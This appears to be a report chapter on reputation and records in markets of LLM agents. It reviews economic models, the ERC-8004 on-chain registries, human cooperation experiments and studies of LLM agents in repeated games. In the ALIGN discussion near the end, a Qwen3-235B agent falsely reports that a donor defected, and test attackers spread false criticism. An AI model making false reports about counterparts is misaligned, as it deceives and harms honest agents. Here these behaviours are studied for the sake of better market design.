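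Honest newcomers are worse off because nobody can distinguish them from cheats returning under new names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large market with occasional mistakes, as long as α is below 0.3. In any equilibrium, veterans must be enough better off than newcomers to discourage players from starting over under a new name. Letting veterans take from newcomers is the least wasteful way to do this because the veterans keep part of what the newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small trades is less efficient because nobody receives the value of the trades they miss.

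A running average that starts at 1.0 does the opposite of what this argument requires. A lower starting score helps only if it leads partners to treat newcomers worse. If the market only publishes who defects, partners would have to do this by defecting, which lowers their own scores. The market therefore needs a higher-order record, under which defecting against a newcomer does not damage a partner's standing, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

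An entry fee could replace the dues. It wastes nothing if the market returns the money to its traders, but it works badly if they value money very differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, poor traders care 100 times as much as rich ones about losing a given sum. If α is 0.1, the fee has to be about 111 to stop a rich trader from cheating and re-entering. That fee would keep poor traders out, because each can earn at most 10 from its whole time in the market.

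Friedman and Resnick also propose that an intermediary issue each person a single name per market. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without learning which one the person uses. Traders can then distrust anyone without such a name, and the market regains nearly full cooperation without charging honest newcomers. For LLM agents, the intermediary would have to limit names per person or company, because one operator can run any number of copies of a program. The method would still fail if operators could borrow other people's identities.

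### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

In Friedman and Resnick's model, every trade is the same size. *Tempting the Agent* adds the possibility that a better reputation attracts more business, so an agent with a good reputation can steal more but also has more business to lose.

The model describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. F is the reputation level, and M is its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports it. Together they determine v, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. In each period the agent either works honestly or steals, with these immediate payoffs:

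- Honest work pays fv − akv − c(q).
- Theft pays θv − kv − r.

Here f is the fee per unit of business and θ is the share of each unit that the agent can steal. The agent must deposit a stake equal to a fraction k of its volume, and it forfeits the stake if it steals. Tying up each unit of stake costs a, honest work of quality q costs c(q), and re-entering the market after a theft costs r.

After honest work, F moves towards the rating that the agent's quality earns, through a running average like Ng and Shen's. After a theft, the agent either restarts under a new name with low F and M or keeps its old name with a lower F. The agent discounts each future period by a factor β and chooses whatever gives the highest total payoff.

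A better reputation never reduces an agent's total payoff, but it can make theft more attractive. The results are clearest when reputation changes very slowly. In that case, if there is no stake, one more unit of business is worth θ to an agent that steals now and f/(1 − β) to one that works honestly forever. If θ is greater than f/(1 − β), the temptation to steal grows with reputation.

The paper's baseline values are θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and r = 0.05. A full reputation brings a volume of 1, and new names start with F and M at 0.01. Suppose β is 0.9 and reputations barely change. An agent with a full reputation can earn 0.6 in total from honest work, or about 0.66 if it steals once and then works honestly under a new name, so it steals. An agent with a volume of 0.3 can earn 0.18 from honest work or 0.17 from theft, so it stays honest. Theft pays more than honest work above a volume of about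 0.45, so clients are safe with moderately trusted agents but lose their money to the most trusted ones.

If β is 0.95, however, honest work is worth 1.2 to the agent with a full reputation, and reputation alone deters it.

An operator therefore needs a stake when agents are too impatient, or can steal too much at once, for future fees to outweigh a theft. With β at 0.9 and a at 0.03, a stake of about 8% of volume is enough to keep even the agent with a full reputation honest in this slow-moving case. The paper also gives a threshold that ignores future business and the cost of quality:

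k = (θ − f − r/v₁) / (1 − a),

where v₁ is the volume at full reputation. With the same values, this comes to 61%. The much lower figure of 8% relies on agents caring about future income and on a new name remaining nearly worthless. If agents could rebuild a reputation quickly, they would need a larger stake to stay honest.

Forcing a thief to restart under a new name generally deters theft better than letting it continue under the old one, because the old name keeps part of its value. The effect depends on the starting score, since restarting at 0.01 punishes the thief but restarting at Ng and Shen's 1.0 would reward it. The result therefore need not contradict Friedman and Resnick's warning about easily replaced names.

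Larger required stakes also lead honest agents to supply lower quality, because tying up money makes extra business less profitable. If a is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can even make high-volume agents more tempted to steal. In the slow-moving case, this never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as a is below the fee. The paper recommends the smallest stake that prevents theft, and its analysis favours staking assets that have few other uses or earn a return while deposited.

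These results are theoretical and assume an agent that optimises perfectly. The formulas for slow-moving reputations closely match the paper's full numerical solution when each new result has a weight of 0.001, but become less accurate as the weight rises to 0.1 and 0.2. Ng and Shen's running average uses a weight of 0.1, so the 8% figure is not reliable for a market like theirs.

### What the ERC-8004 registries record

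De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004*, a standard for publishing agents' identities and feedback on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A fuller version of the specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, defines three registries.

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its name, description and contact addresses. The file can also list the kinds of trust evidence the agent supports. The owner can transfer the token, and because feedback attaches to the agent's number, a buyer gets the seller's reputation along with it. An owner with bad feedback can also leave it behind by registering another agent.

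The reputation registry stores feedback from clients, who may be people or other agents. Each entry has a score from 0 to 100, with optional tags and an optional link to a file with details such as the task or proof of payment. Quicknode's newer documentation, *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), instead describes a more flexible number with a decimal scale.

In the fuller specification, an agent that accepts a task is expected to sign an authorisation that lets the client leave feedback. This reduces spam, but it also means that a client cannot complain without the agent's signature. Clients can revoke their feedback, and anyone can attach a response, for example to show that the agent gave a refund. An agent could respond that it was punishing a known cheat, but the registry has no rule for deciding whether that is true.

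The validation registry holds the results of independent checks, also on a scale from 0 to 100. A validator might run the job again, verify a cryptographic proof or use secure hardware to confirm what the agent did. Only the agent's owner or operator can request a check through the registry, so a client who suspects an agent cannot. Whoever runs the validation service sets any penalties for dishonest validators.

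The registry can calculate an average score, which weights old and new feedback equally, so it falls as slowly as cumulative votes do when a veteran defects. Clients who want a running average or a short window must compute it themselves or use an outside scoring service. They must also choose whose feedback to count, because one operator can create many false clients to praise its own agent. Ethereum's specification warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to these Sybil attacks. A code library for a later version, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, requires users to name the clients whose feedback to include.

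ERC-8004 also leaves clients to decide what to do about a bad score. It does not handle payments, and its reputation registry imposes no fines and excludes nobody. By itself, it does little more than publish scores, although clients who choose agents from the registry can avoid those with bad ones.

Early use of the registries suggests that most clients will find little feedback. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* analyses data from Ethereum's main network between 29 January and 9 June 2026. About 95% of registered agents had no recorded client, and only 35 agents had more than four. Agents rarely gave each other feedback. About 40% of agents belonged to owners with more than 250 each, which shows how easily one owner can accumulate names. OB-David notes that high transaction costs may discourage activity on the main network and that other networks, such as Base,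 have much more feedback. On the main network, though, nearly all the registered agents a client can choose from have no record, so how the client treats such agents matters more than how it averages scores.

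## Publishing records when partners are assigned: human experiments

Economists have run several experiments that come close to testing publication alone. A computer pairs people at random in each round and shows them something about their partner's past, and nobody can refuse a partner or leave. Most of these experiments use a prisoner's dilemma with real money and no known last round, so the earlier calculations apply to them directly. Records usually raise cooperation, but the size of the effect varies a lot and many people keep defecting.

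### Showing a partner's last move

*Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) used the same prisoner's dilemma as the earlier calculations, with payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 cents. Each game continued after every round with probability 0.9, so it lasted ten rounds on average, and each session had about ten games. The participants were undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, mostly in groups of 14.

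Some groups knew nothing about their partners' pasts, others saw what the partner had done in the previous round, and a third set saw only the average of the two players' payoffs in the partner's previous match. An average of 15 cents meant that one of the two had defected but did not show which, so participants could not tell a victim from a cheat. For comparison, participants in some groups kept the same partner for a whole game.

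| What participants saw | Participants | Cooperation, first half of session | Cooperation, second half | Cooperation, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about a new partner | 56 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Average payoff in the new partner's last match | 56 | 18.6% | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| New partner's last action | 42 | 19.8% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Own history with a fixed partner | 56 | 46.2% | 63.4% | 54.9% |

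Showing the last action more than doubled the average rate of cooperation, but five out of six choices were still defections. The difference from the groups without information was not statistically significant. Only three sessions used this record, and their cooperation rates ranged from 9% to 28%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The improvement with average payoffs was significant, so a precise record of who had defected did no better than an ambiguous one.

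Duffy and Ochs conclude that how people are matched matters more than what they know about each other. They also changed the matching partway through four sessions, without giving participants any records. Groups that had learned to cooperate with fixed partners largely stopped when the computer began pairing them at random, while groups that had learned to defect under random pairing started cooperating once they had fixed partners. Since the same people behaved so differently, selfishness alone does not explain the low cooperation under random matching.

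By the earlier calculation, a bad record deters defection here only if partners cooperate with clean traders at least 56 percentage points more often than with known defectors. The record goes back only one round, so the same threshold applies to a single defection and to permanent defection. The overall cooperation rates do not show whether participants met this threshold, because if more than 80% of partners have just defected, even a group that responds faithfully to the record will mostly defect.

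A single permanent defector can leave most of a group with defections on their records. Suppose that 13 members of a group of 14 start by cooperating and then copy whatever their current partner did in the previous round, while the fourteenth always defects. From the second round, anyone who meets the defector also defects. That defection goes on the punisher's record, so the punisher's next partner defects in turn, and the pattern repeats. Each chain of punishment keeps one bad record in circulation, and the permanent defector starts another chain whenever it meets someone with a clean record. After about ten rounds, on average, more than half of the other 13 have a defection on their record, although none of them would have defected against a partner with a clean record.

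Many participants seemed willing to cooperate if others would. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 people how many of the other 13 in their group would have to cooperate in a single game before they would too. A third said they never would. The rest answered eight on average, so they typically wanted a majority to cooperate first. When these willing participants then played repeated games without records, they cooperated in only 6.5% of rounds. A published record can help such people cooperate if it shows that others are cooperating, but a record full of defections gives them more reason to defect.

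Initial gains in cooperation may also fade. Duffy and Ochs describe an earlier experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000), who revealed different parts of a partner's history in a modified prisoner's dilemma. The type of disclosure strongly affected cooperation at first, but cooperation declined with experience under every type.

### Attaching names to the record

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found much more cooperation in groups of four. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors earned 10 each, while a defector matched with a cooperator earned 30 and left the cooperator with 5. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.95, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. The experiment recruited 160 participants at Purdue University, 40 for each of four conditions. Each participant played five games, each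 time with new people.

| What participants could see or do | Average cooperation |
| --- | --- |
| See what happened in their own matches, without names | 59.5% |
| See every action in the group, without names | 58.6% |
| See their own matches without names, and pay 5 points to take 10 from a partner | 74.2% |
| See every action in the group, listed by participant | 81.5% |

Publishing every action without names made no difference to cooperation. Participants could see that someone had defected but not whether it was their current partner, so they could punish the defector only by also defecting on innocent people, which most were reluctant to do. Attaching an identity to each action raised cooperation by 22 percentage points compared with the groups that saw only their own matches.

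That gain probably overstates what a published record would achieve in a large market. In a group of four, each participant meets every other about seven times in a 20-round game, so names let people recognise those who have cheated them personally. Camera and Casari found that participants tended to rely on this and to disregard how a partner had treated others. This is direct reciprocity, whereas a reputation score has to influence partners who have never met the defector.

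Personal punishment raised cooperation by 15 percentage points without any public record, a result not significantly different from that with named records. After seeing what their partner had done, participants could pay 5 points to reduce the partner's earnings. A self-interested participant should never do this, because it lowers their own earnings and no future partner can see it. The option also let participants who had cooperated punish a partner who cheated without defecting themselves.

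### Records that participants must supply

In the experiments above, the software recorded everybody's behavior. In *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Kamei and Nesterov (2024) left the reporting to participants. They recruited 360 students at the University of York and used the same payoffs and continuation probability as Camera and Casari, but with groups of eight. Partners were anonymous, so participants could not recognize people who had cheated them. This makes the experiment a better test of whether strangers respond to a record.

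After each round, participants could report what their partner had done, and the software allowed only truthful reports. Reporting was free in some groups and cost one point in others, a small charge given that moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gained each person 15 points. A report either went only to the partner's next partner or stayed on a public record for everyone who met that partner later in the game.

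| Reporting rule | Share of actions reported | Cooperation, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reporting | None | 35.2% |
| Free, to the next partner | 71.7% | 49.7% |
| Free, to a public record | 77.5% | 58.2% |
| One point, to the next partner | 20.7% | No significant gain over no reporting |
| One point, to a public record | 28.4% | Significantly higher than with no reporting |

The one-point charge, worth less than a penny, stopped most reporting. When reports went only to the next partner, that partner saw one about a fifth of the time, too rarely to improve cooperation. A public record made up for much of the missing information because reports accumulated. At a reporting rate of 28%, a participant would have between five and six reports after 20 rounds. Participants took several games to learn how to use this sparse record, but in later games they cooperated about as much as those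 with free public reporting.

When participants had to pay to report a partner publicly, the reports were a biased sample. Cooperators reported 56% of the partners who had defected on them and 39% of those who had cooperated, while defectors reported less than a fifth of their partners. When two defectors met, usually neither reported the other, so an empty record was weak evidence of good conduct. Kamei and Nesterov suggest that cooperators who paid to report a defector did so partly because they resented earning less than the person who exploited them. In a market that relies on this motive, victims will report more often than satisfied customers.

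Kamei and Nesterov also estimated which strategies best explained people's choices. With a free public record, about 49% of participants appeared to base their decisions on the partner's reported past, compared with 31% when reporting cost a point. With these payoffs, permanent defection stops being profitable once about 26% of partners defect in response. Both shares exceed that threshold, but the 31% does so only slightly, and some defections went unreported. The comparison is rough because the estimates depend on which strategies the researchers included.

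The most common of these reputation strategies was to cooperate with anyone who had cooperated in at least half of their reported rounds. This rule punishes frequent defectors but not occasional ones. Someone who cheats every third partner, and whose partners report everything, still has a 67% cooperation record, so people who follow the rule will keep cooperating with them. The public record showed all the reported defections, but many participants who read it were lenient.

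The best evidence for deterrence comes from the first round of each game, when the record was blank and nobody could use it to tell good partners from bad ones. Participants cooperated 47% of the time if no reporting was possible, compared with 72% if they could report to a public record for free, 68% if they could report to the next partner for free, and 66% if they had to pay to use the public record. Many of them apparently cooperated because they expected future partners to learn what they had done.

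Part of this first-round gain may have come from optimism. Participants who expected the record to make others behave well had more reason to cooperate, particularly after earlier games had gone well. Duffy and Ochs found no significant effect in the opening round of their sessions, where 43% cooperated whether or not the next partner would see their action. But their participants had not yet played the game, whereas the York figures are averages over up to six games.

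Under every reporting rule, cooperation also fell as each game went on. Even with free reports and a permanent public record, participants defected in about four rounds out of ten. Kamei and Nesterov regard their experiment as a conservative test because participants couldn't compete to be chosen as partners, and such competition would normally make a good record more valuable.

### Why some records worked better than others

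The payoffs explain part of the difference between the experiments. For each experiment, the table compares the game with the most informative individual record to the same game without a record. The third column gives the share of partners who must defect against a permanent defector to make permanent defection unprofitable, assuming that everyone cooperates with people with clean records.

| Experiment and record | Group size | Response needed | Cooperation without a record | Cooperation with a record |
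| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duffy and Ochs, last action | 14 | 56% | 7.5% | 17.3% |
| Camera and Casari, full named histories | 4 | 26% | 59.5% | 81.5% |
| Kamei and Nesterov, free public reports | 8 | 26% | 35.2% | 58.2% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, the one-round gain from cheating a cooperator equaled the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the other two experiments, it was only a third as large. Games in those two also lasted twice as long on average, and the groups were smaller. Camera and Casari mention these three differences in explaining why their participants cooperated much more than Duffy and Ochs's. The Pittsburgh record was also much shorter, showing only one action.

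The gain within each experiment is more informative than the level of cooperation it reached. Kamei and Nesterov point out that an earlier experiment by Kamei, with groups of four and the same payoffs and continuation probability as Camera and Casari, produced only 33% cooperation without a record. Camera and Casari's figure was nearly 60%. Different groups of people can behave very differently under almost identical rules, so a market operator cannot assume that a cooperation rate from one population will hold in another.

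Under Takahashi's conditions, neither set of payoffs gives people a strict incentive to punish based on a first-order record. The York participants still responded to records often enough to sustain a good deal of cooperation, so records can help people cooperate even without that incentive.

Helping games, where only one of the two people makes a decision, have given more encouraging results with very simple records. In *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) found that people gave more often to recipients who had been generous to others, even though those recipients could never repay them. This matched the basic prediction of image scoring.

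Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, then varied what the giver could see. As Duffy and Ochs describe the game, the computer paired participants at random and chose one of them to decide. That person could take a small payoff and leave the other with nothing, or take nothing and give the other a large payoff. When generosity was expensive, people gave much more if later partners would see a score based on their choices than if there was no score. Giving rose further when people could also see how the recipient's previous partner had behaved, which would help them recognise a justified refusal.

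A lower cost of punishment does not explain the advantage of helping games. The prisoner's dilemma in Pittsburgh is equivalent to two simultaneous acts of help. Each participant starts with 10 cents and can give it up to provide the other with 20. If both help, each ends up with 20 cents, and the other three outcomes also match the game's payoffs. Withholding help therefore saves a participant 10 cents whether the decisions are simultaneous or separate.

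People probably interpret a refusal to cooperate differently in the two games. In a helping game, the recipient can't harm the giver in that round, so the giver mainly has to decide whether the recipient deserves help. Refusing someone with a bad score carries little risk and is easy to understand. In a prisoner's dilemma, both people act at once and each may expect the other to defect. A recorded defection could be an attempt to cheat, a punishment or self-protection. The next partner sees the same entry in all three cases and may respond by defecting on someone who would have cooperated.

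A helping game reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it, as the weakness of image scoring shows. Richer records can help in both kinds of game. Kamei and Nesterov cite an experiment by Stahl (2013) in which a colour-coded label, similar to the standing rule, improved cooperation between randomly matched people. They contrast it with work by Bigoni and colleagues (2020), where a numerical balance of help given and received did not remove the incentive to free-ride. So a summary of past conduct can be easy to read and still omit what people need to know to punish fairly.

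The early successes in helping games are also weaker evidence for a lasting market than they may appear. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels used a game with a fixed end, so self-interested players should never have given anything. The giving they observed must have come from something else, such as a wish to be fair or a failure to reason back from the last round. Duffy and Ochs note that such experiments leave open whether a record can sustain cooperation once people have more experience.

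In a later helping game with an uncertain end, Camera and Casari let recipients pay to report how their partners had treated them. According to Kamei and Nesterov, these reports stayed visible for up to six rounds but did not improve cooperation. Reporting cost one point and each act of help created a net gain of six, so reporting was more expensive relative to the gains from cooperation than it was in York. Helping games may make it easier to act on a bad record, but they don't give victims a stronger reason to pay to publish one.

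## Checking whether LLM agents act on a published record

Tewolde and colleagues tested LLM agents under rules much like those in the human experiments, with random partners, a record of the last three rounds and no way to leave. The same models also played with fixed partners, with a mediator and with binding contracts, so the results show how publication alone compares with stronger rules.

### Six models in four games

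The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points and used neutral labels instead of "cooperate" and "defect". When there were records, they also told each agent that another round would follow with probability 0.8, and that future partners would see its action and might respond to it. In practice the software ran 15 rounds and weighted later rounds less, to reflect the chance that the game would have ended by then. They repeated each combination of model, game and rule three times.

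The agents played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier calculations.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Undercutting a partner by 1 therefore always pays, until both are at 2.
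- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to hand over more money, while a trustee decides whether to share the returns. Neither sees the other's choice first.

The table converts the average payoffs in each game to a scale on which 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
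| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| First-order records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Higher-order records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Fixed partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the figures for the first three rules and for fixed partners are also cooperation rates, because each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the group's total. Agents with first-order records cooperated about 41% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 77% for agents with a fixed partner. Duffy and Ochs found a gap of similar size among people playing for the same payoffs.

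The trust game makes the records look more effective than they were. Without it, the average score for first-order records falls from 0.32 to 0.21. The two players earn 20 between them if the investor invests, whether or not the trustee shares, and 8 if it doesn't invest. The trust game score of 0.67 therefore means that investors invested about two-thirds of the time, and does not measure how often trustees kept everything. Trustees may have shared fairly often, since investing benefits the investor only if trustees share more than half the time. In the traveller's dilemma, records did not help.

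Even the improvement in the prisoner's dilemma, from 10% to 41%, may not be entirely due to the records. The agents with no mechanism played a single game, while those with records also knew that more rounds would probably follow. A cleaner comparison would give both groups repeated games with new partners and show records to only one group.

### Where deterrence broke down

Agents acted on bad records, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They did not seem deterred by the harm to their own records, though a self-interested trader might avoid defecting for that reason.

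Some of those defections would have happened whatever the record showed, but probably not all. If agents had treated cooperators just as harshly, cooperating with at most 20% of them, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would have averaged at most 37%, even if everyone had cooperated in the first round. It actually averaged 41%.

The problem was that agents rewarded a good record too little. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

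In an example with invented rates, 70% of agents cooperate with a partner that has no history, 60% with one that has just cooperated and 10% with one that has just defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, a trader that always cooperates earns an average of 1.4 in the first round and 1.2 in each of the next four, or 6.2 in total. A trader that always defects earns an average of 2.4 in the first round and 1.2 in each of the next four, or 7.2 in total. Defection therefore earns more, even though nine out of ten partners punish it.

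Deterring defection here requires agents to cooperate with clean traders 62.5 percentage points more often than with known defectors. They cooperate with clean traders only 60% of the time, so even if every agent punished every defector, the gap would be 60 points, just short of what is needed. Raising cooperation with clean traders to 75% would be enough, without any extra punishment.

The agents' written reasoning suggests why they gained so little from good records. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. With records, agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their explanations, an unusually high share. Agents with fixed partners occasionally gave reciprocity as a reason, but agents with records did not. These stated reasons are consistent with how the agents played, though they may not be what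 determined the agents' choices. Tewolde and colleagues also suggest that free-riding may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors may be enough to spoil cooperation for everyone.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record, all the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut their partners 50–100% of the time. They could not have been punishing earlier defection, so the prospect of a bad record was not enough to deter them. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also defected at high rates in the first round with fixed partners, which suggests that these games were difficult for them under either rule.

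Agents did much better in a stag hunt, a game in which a player does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates too. With first-order records they earned an average of 4.96 out of 5, compared with 3.67 when they played once without records. They could evidently follow the prompts and coordinate on a good outcome when exploiting a cooperator gained them nothing.

The results for individual models are too noisy to rank them. In the prisoner's dilemma with first-order records, GPT-4o earned the most and Gemini without reasoning earned the least. When Tewolde and colleagues lowered the continuation probability to 0.7, Gemini without reasoning earned the most and GPT-4o came second from last.

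### Longer records and longer games

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record and the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives cooperation rates calculated from their average payoffs.

| Rounds shown | Continuation probability | First-order records | Higher-order records | Fixed partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.8 | 49% | 54% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 41% | 36% | 77% |
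| 4 | 0.8 | 42% | 41% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 54% | 47% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 32% | 41% | 84% |

They conclude that traders with records tend to cooperate more when the record is shorter or the game is likely to end sooner. The second result is surprising, because a trader who expects a longer game has more to lose from a bad record.

The way they average the rounds could explain part of the decline in cooperation. A lower continuation probability gives more weight to the first round, when agents have no history and cooperate most. Suppose 70% cooperate in the first round and 33% in every later one, whatever the continuation probability. The weighted average would fall from 44% to 37% as the probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9. With first-order records, cooperation fell further, from 54% to 32%, so the weighting may not be the whole explanation. With higher-order records, cooperation did not decline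 steadily.

The evidence on record length is also uneven. Cooperation fell when the record grew from two rounds to three, but not when it grew from three to four. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that LLMs may handle long histories poorly. The drop could also occur because a longer record keeps each defection visible for longer, including defections meant as punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation averaged about 44% across the five settings with either first-order or higher-order records. The difference in the main results came mostly from the trust game. Still, the extra information in higher-order records did not produce the improvement that the theory of justified punishment would suggest.

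### Mediation and contracts

The two most effective rules changed what an agent could gain from defecting in the current round, so they did not depend on future partners.

For mediation, each agent proposed a mediator that would play for any agent that delegated to it. The agents voted on the proposals and then chose whether to delegate to the winner or play for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If its partner delegates, an agent therefore earns 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting on its own.

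A badly designed mediator can let other players exploit its users. In one sample prompt, the mediator cooperates even when only one player delegates, so the other player can defect and get a payoff of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The share was about 22% lower in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to a good mediator. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85.

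Contracts attached payments to actions and took effect only if every player signed. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players could agree that anyone who cooperates receives 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each earns 2. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 3 but pays 2, leaving 1. Cooperating with a defector also earns 2, compared with 1 for mutual defection, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does.

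Contracts require a system that can enforce the payments, and they may divide the gains unequally. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Claude's low average came mainly from the public goods game, where its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

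They also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Average payoffs rose to 0.99 with fixed partners and about 1.00 with mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. They did not run this simulation for records because it requires match-ups between models that they could not sensibly construct. Their finding that competition between models strengthens cooperation therefore does not cover published records.

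### Letting agents write assessments of each other

LLM agents had already played helping games with information about past behavior. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes used a donor game, but they tested each model only against itself and in a game with a known end.

Zhu and colleagues later tested games with no fixed end and found much more cooperation than Tewolde and colleagues did. In Zhu and colleagues' system, ALIGN, an agent's partner publishes a message about what the agent did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The software does not check whether the message is true, and everyone can read it for the rest of the game.

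Two of their games come close to publication alone:

- In the donation game, nine agents meet in pairs over 36 rounds, and the donor can pay 1 to give the recipient 5. Each agent is the donor four times.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, five agents play over 10 rounds. Both members of a pair can make the same donation at once, which gives payoffs of 5, 4, 0 and −1. Each agent plays four times.

No pair meets twice in either game, and an agent that reads a bad report can respond only by withholding its donation. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran the same games without messages, so the agents knew only what had happened in their own matches. Each run appears to have used a single model for all agents.

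| Model | Donation game, no messages | Donation game, messages | Prisoner's dilemma, no messages | Prisoner's dilemma, messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 0% | 95% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 91% | 95% |
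| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 5% | 23% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 0% | 17% |

Messages raised average cooperation across the eight models from 6% to 86% in the donation game and from 12% to 65% in the prisoner's dilemma.

The best evidence that the messages deterred defection is that two models almost stopped cooperating when the future mattered less. When the prompt said the donation game would end after exactly 36 rounds, cooperation with messages fell from 100% to 0% for DeepSeek with reasoning and from 98% to 2% for o4-mini. The agents played 36 rounds in both versions, so they were responding to what they expected to happen later. These two models also almost never cooperated when the prompt gave future payoffs very little weight, with a discount factor of 0.1. At 0.5, they cooperated 80% and 97% of the time. GPT-4o mini cooperated at least 96% of the time in all of these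 versions.

The default prompts included advice on how to reason about equilibria, including working backwards from a known last round, which may have contributed to the collapse in the finite game. Zhu and colleagues removed this advice from the games with no fixed end and found little overall effect. In the donation game, DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini both cooperated 100% of the time without the advice, but Kimi's cooperation rate fell from 73% to 46% and LLaMA's from 94% to 58%.

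The format of the reports also affected cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompt explained that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Even with this explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with written messages. A designer who publishes only a number should at least tell the agents what it means.

Written messages can also be wrong. One agent running Qwen3-235B received a donation, then announced that the donor had defected and urged others not to cooperate with it. Zhu and colleagues found that most models could still limit their losses to dishonest agents. When they added an agent that always defected, the others cooperated with it less as its defections accumulated. When two attackers praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else, agents running most of the models still earned more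 than the attackers. These results show agents protecting themselves from defectors rather than deterring defection.

### Why the two studies reached different results

Neither group tested its agents in the other's games, so it is uncertain how much each difference between the studies matters. The payoffs are probably a large part of the explanation. In both prisoner's dilemmas, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, but it raises the partner's by 2 in Tewolde and colleagues' version and by 5 in Zhu and colleagues'. An agent in the second game therefore loses much more when a future partner refuses to cooperate.

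With the higher benefit and a discount factor of 0.99, agents need to cooperate with clean traders only about 20 percentage points more often than with known defectors to deter permanent defection, compared with 62.5 points in the other study. Most of this difference comes from the higher benefit, since the required gap would still be only 25 points with a discount factor of 0.8. A record that agents follow only some of the time could therefore deter defection in the higher-benefit study but not in the other.

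Mixed populations are another possible reason. An agent that always meets copies of itself may find its partners' behavior easier to anticipate. In the other study, agents faced a range of models, including some that defected unpredictably. GPT-4o sometimes recognized which action was best but still chose at random to remain unpredictable. Other agents could not easily tell this from an attempt to cheat, and they responded with defections that were also added to the record.

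The records also differed in content. A list of recent moves leaves each agent to decide what counts as good conduct, whereas a message can include praise or criticism of an action. The results with 1s and 0s suggest that this guidance matters, although the messages also stayed visible throughout the game instead of disappearing after three rounds.

The type of game probably also had some effect. Within ALIGN, most models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the donation game, even though a donation had the same cost and benefit in both. LLaMA's cooperation rate fell from 94% to 17%. The comparison is not exact, because the prisoner's dilemma was shorter and had a smaller group, but human experiments have also given more encouraging results in helping games.

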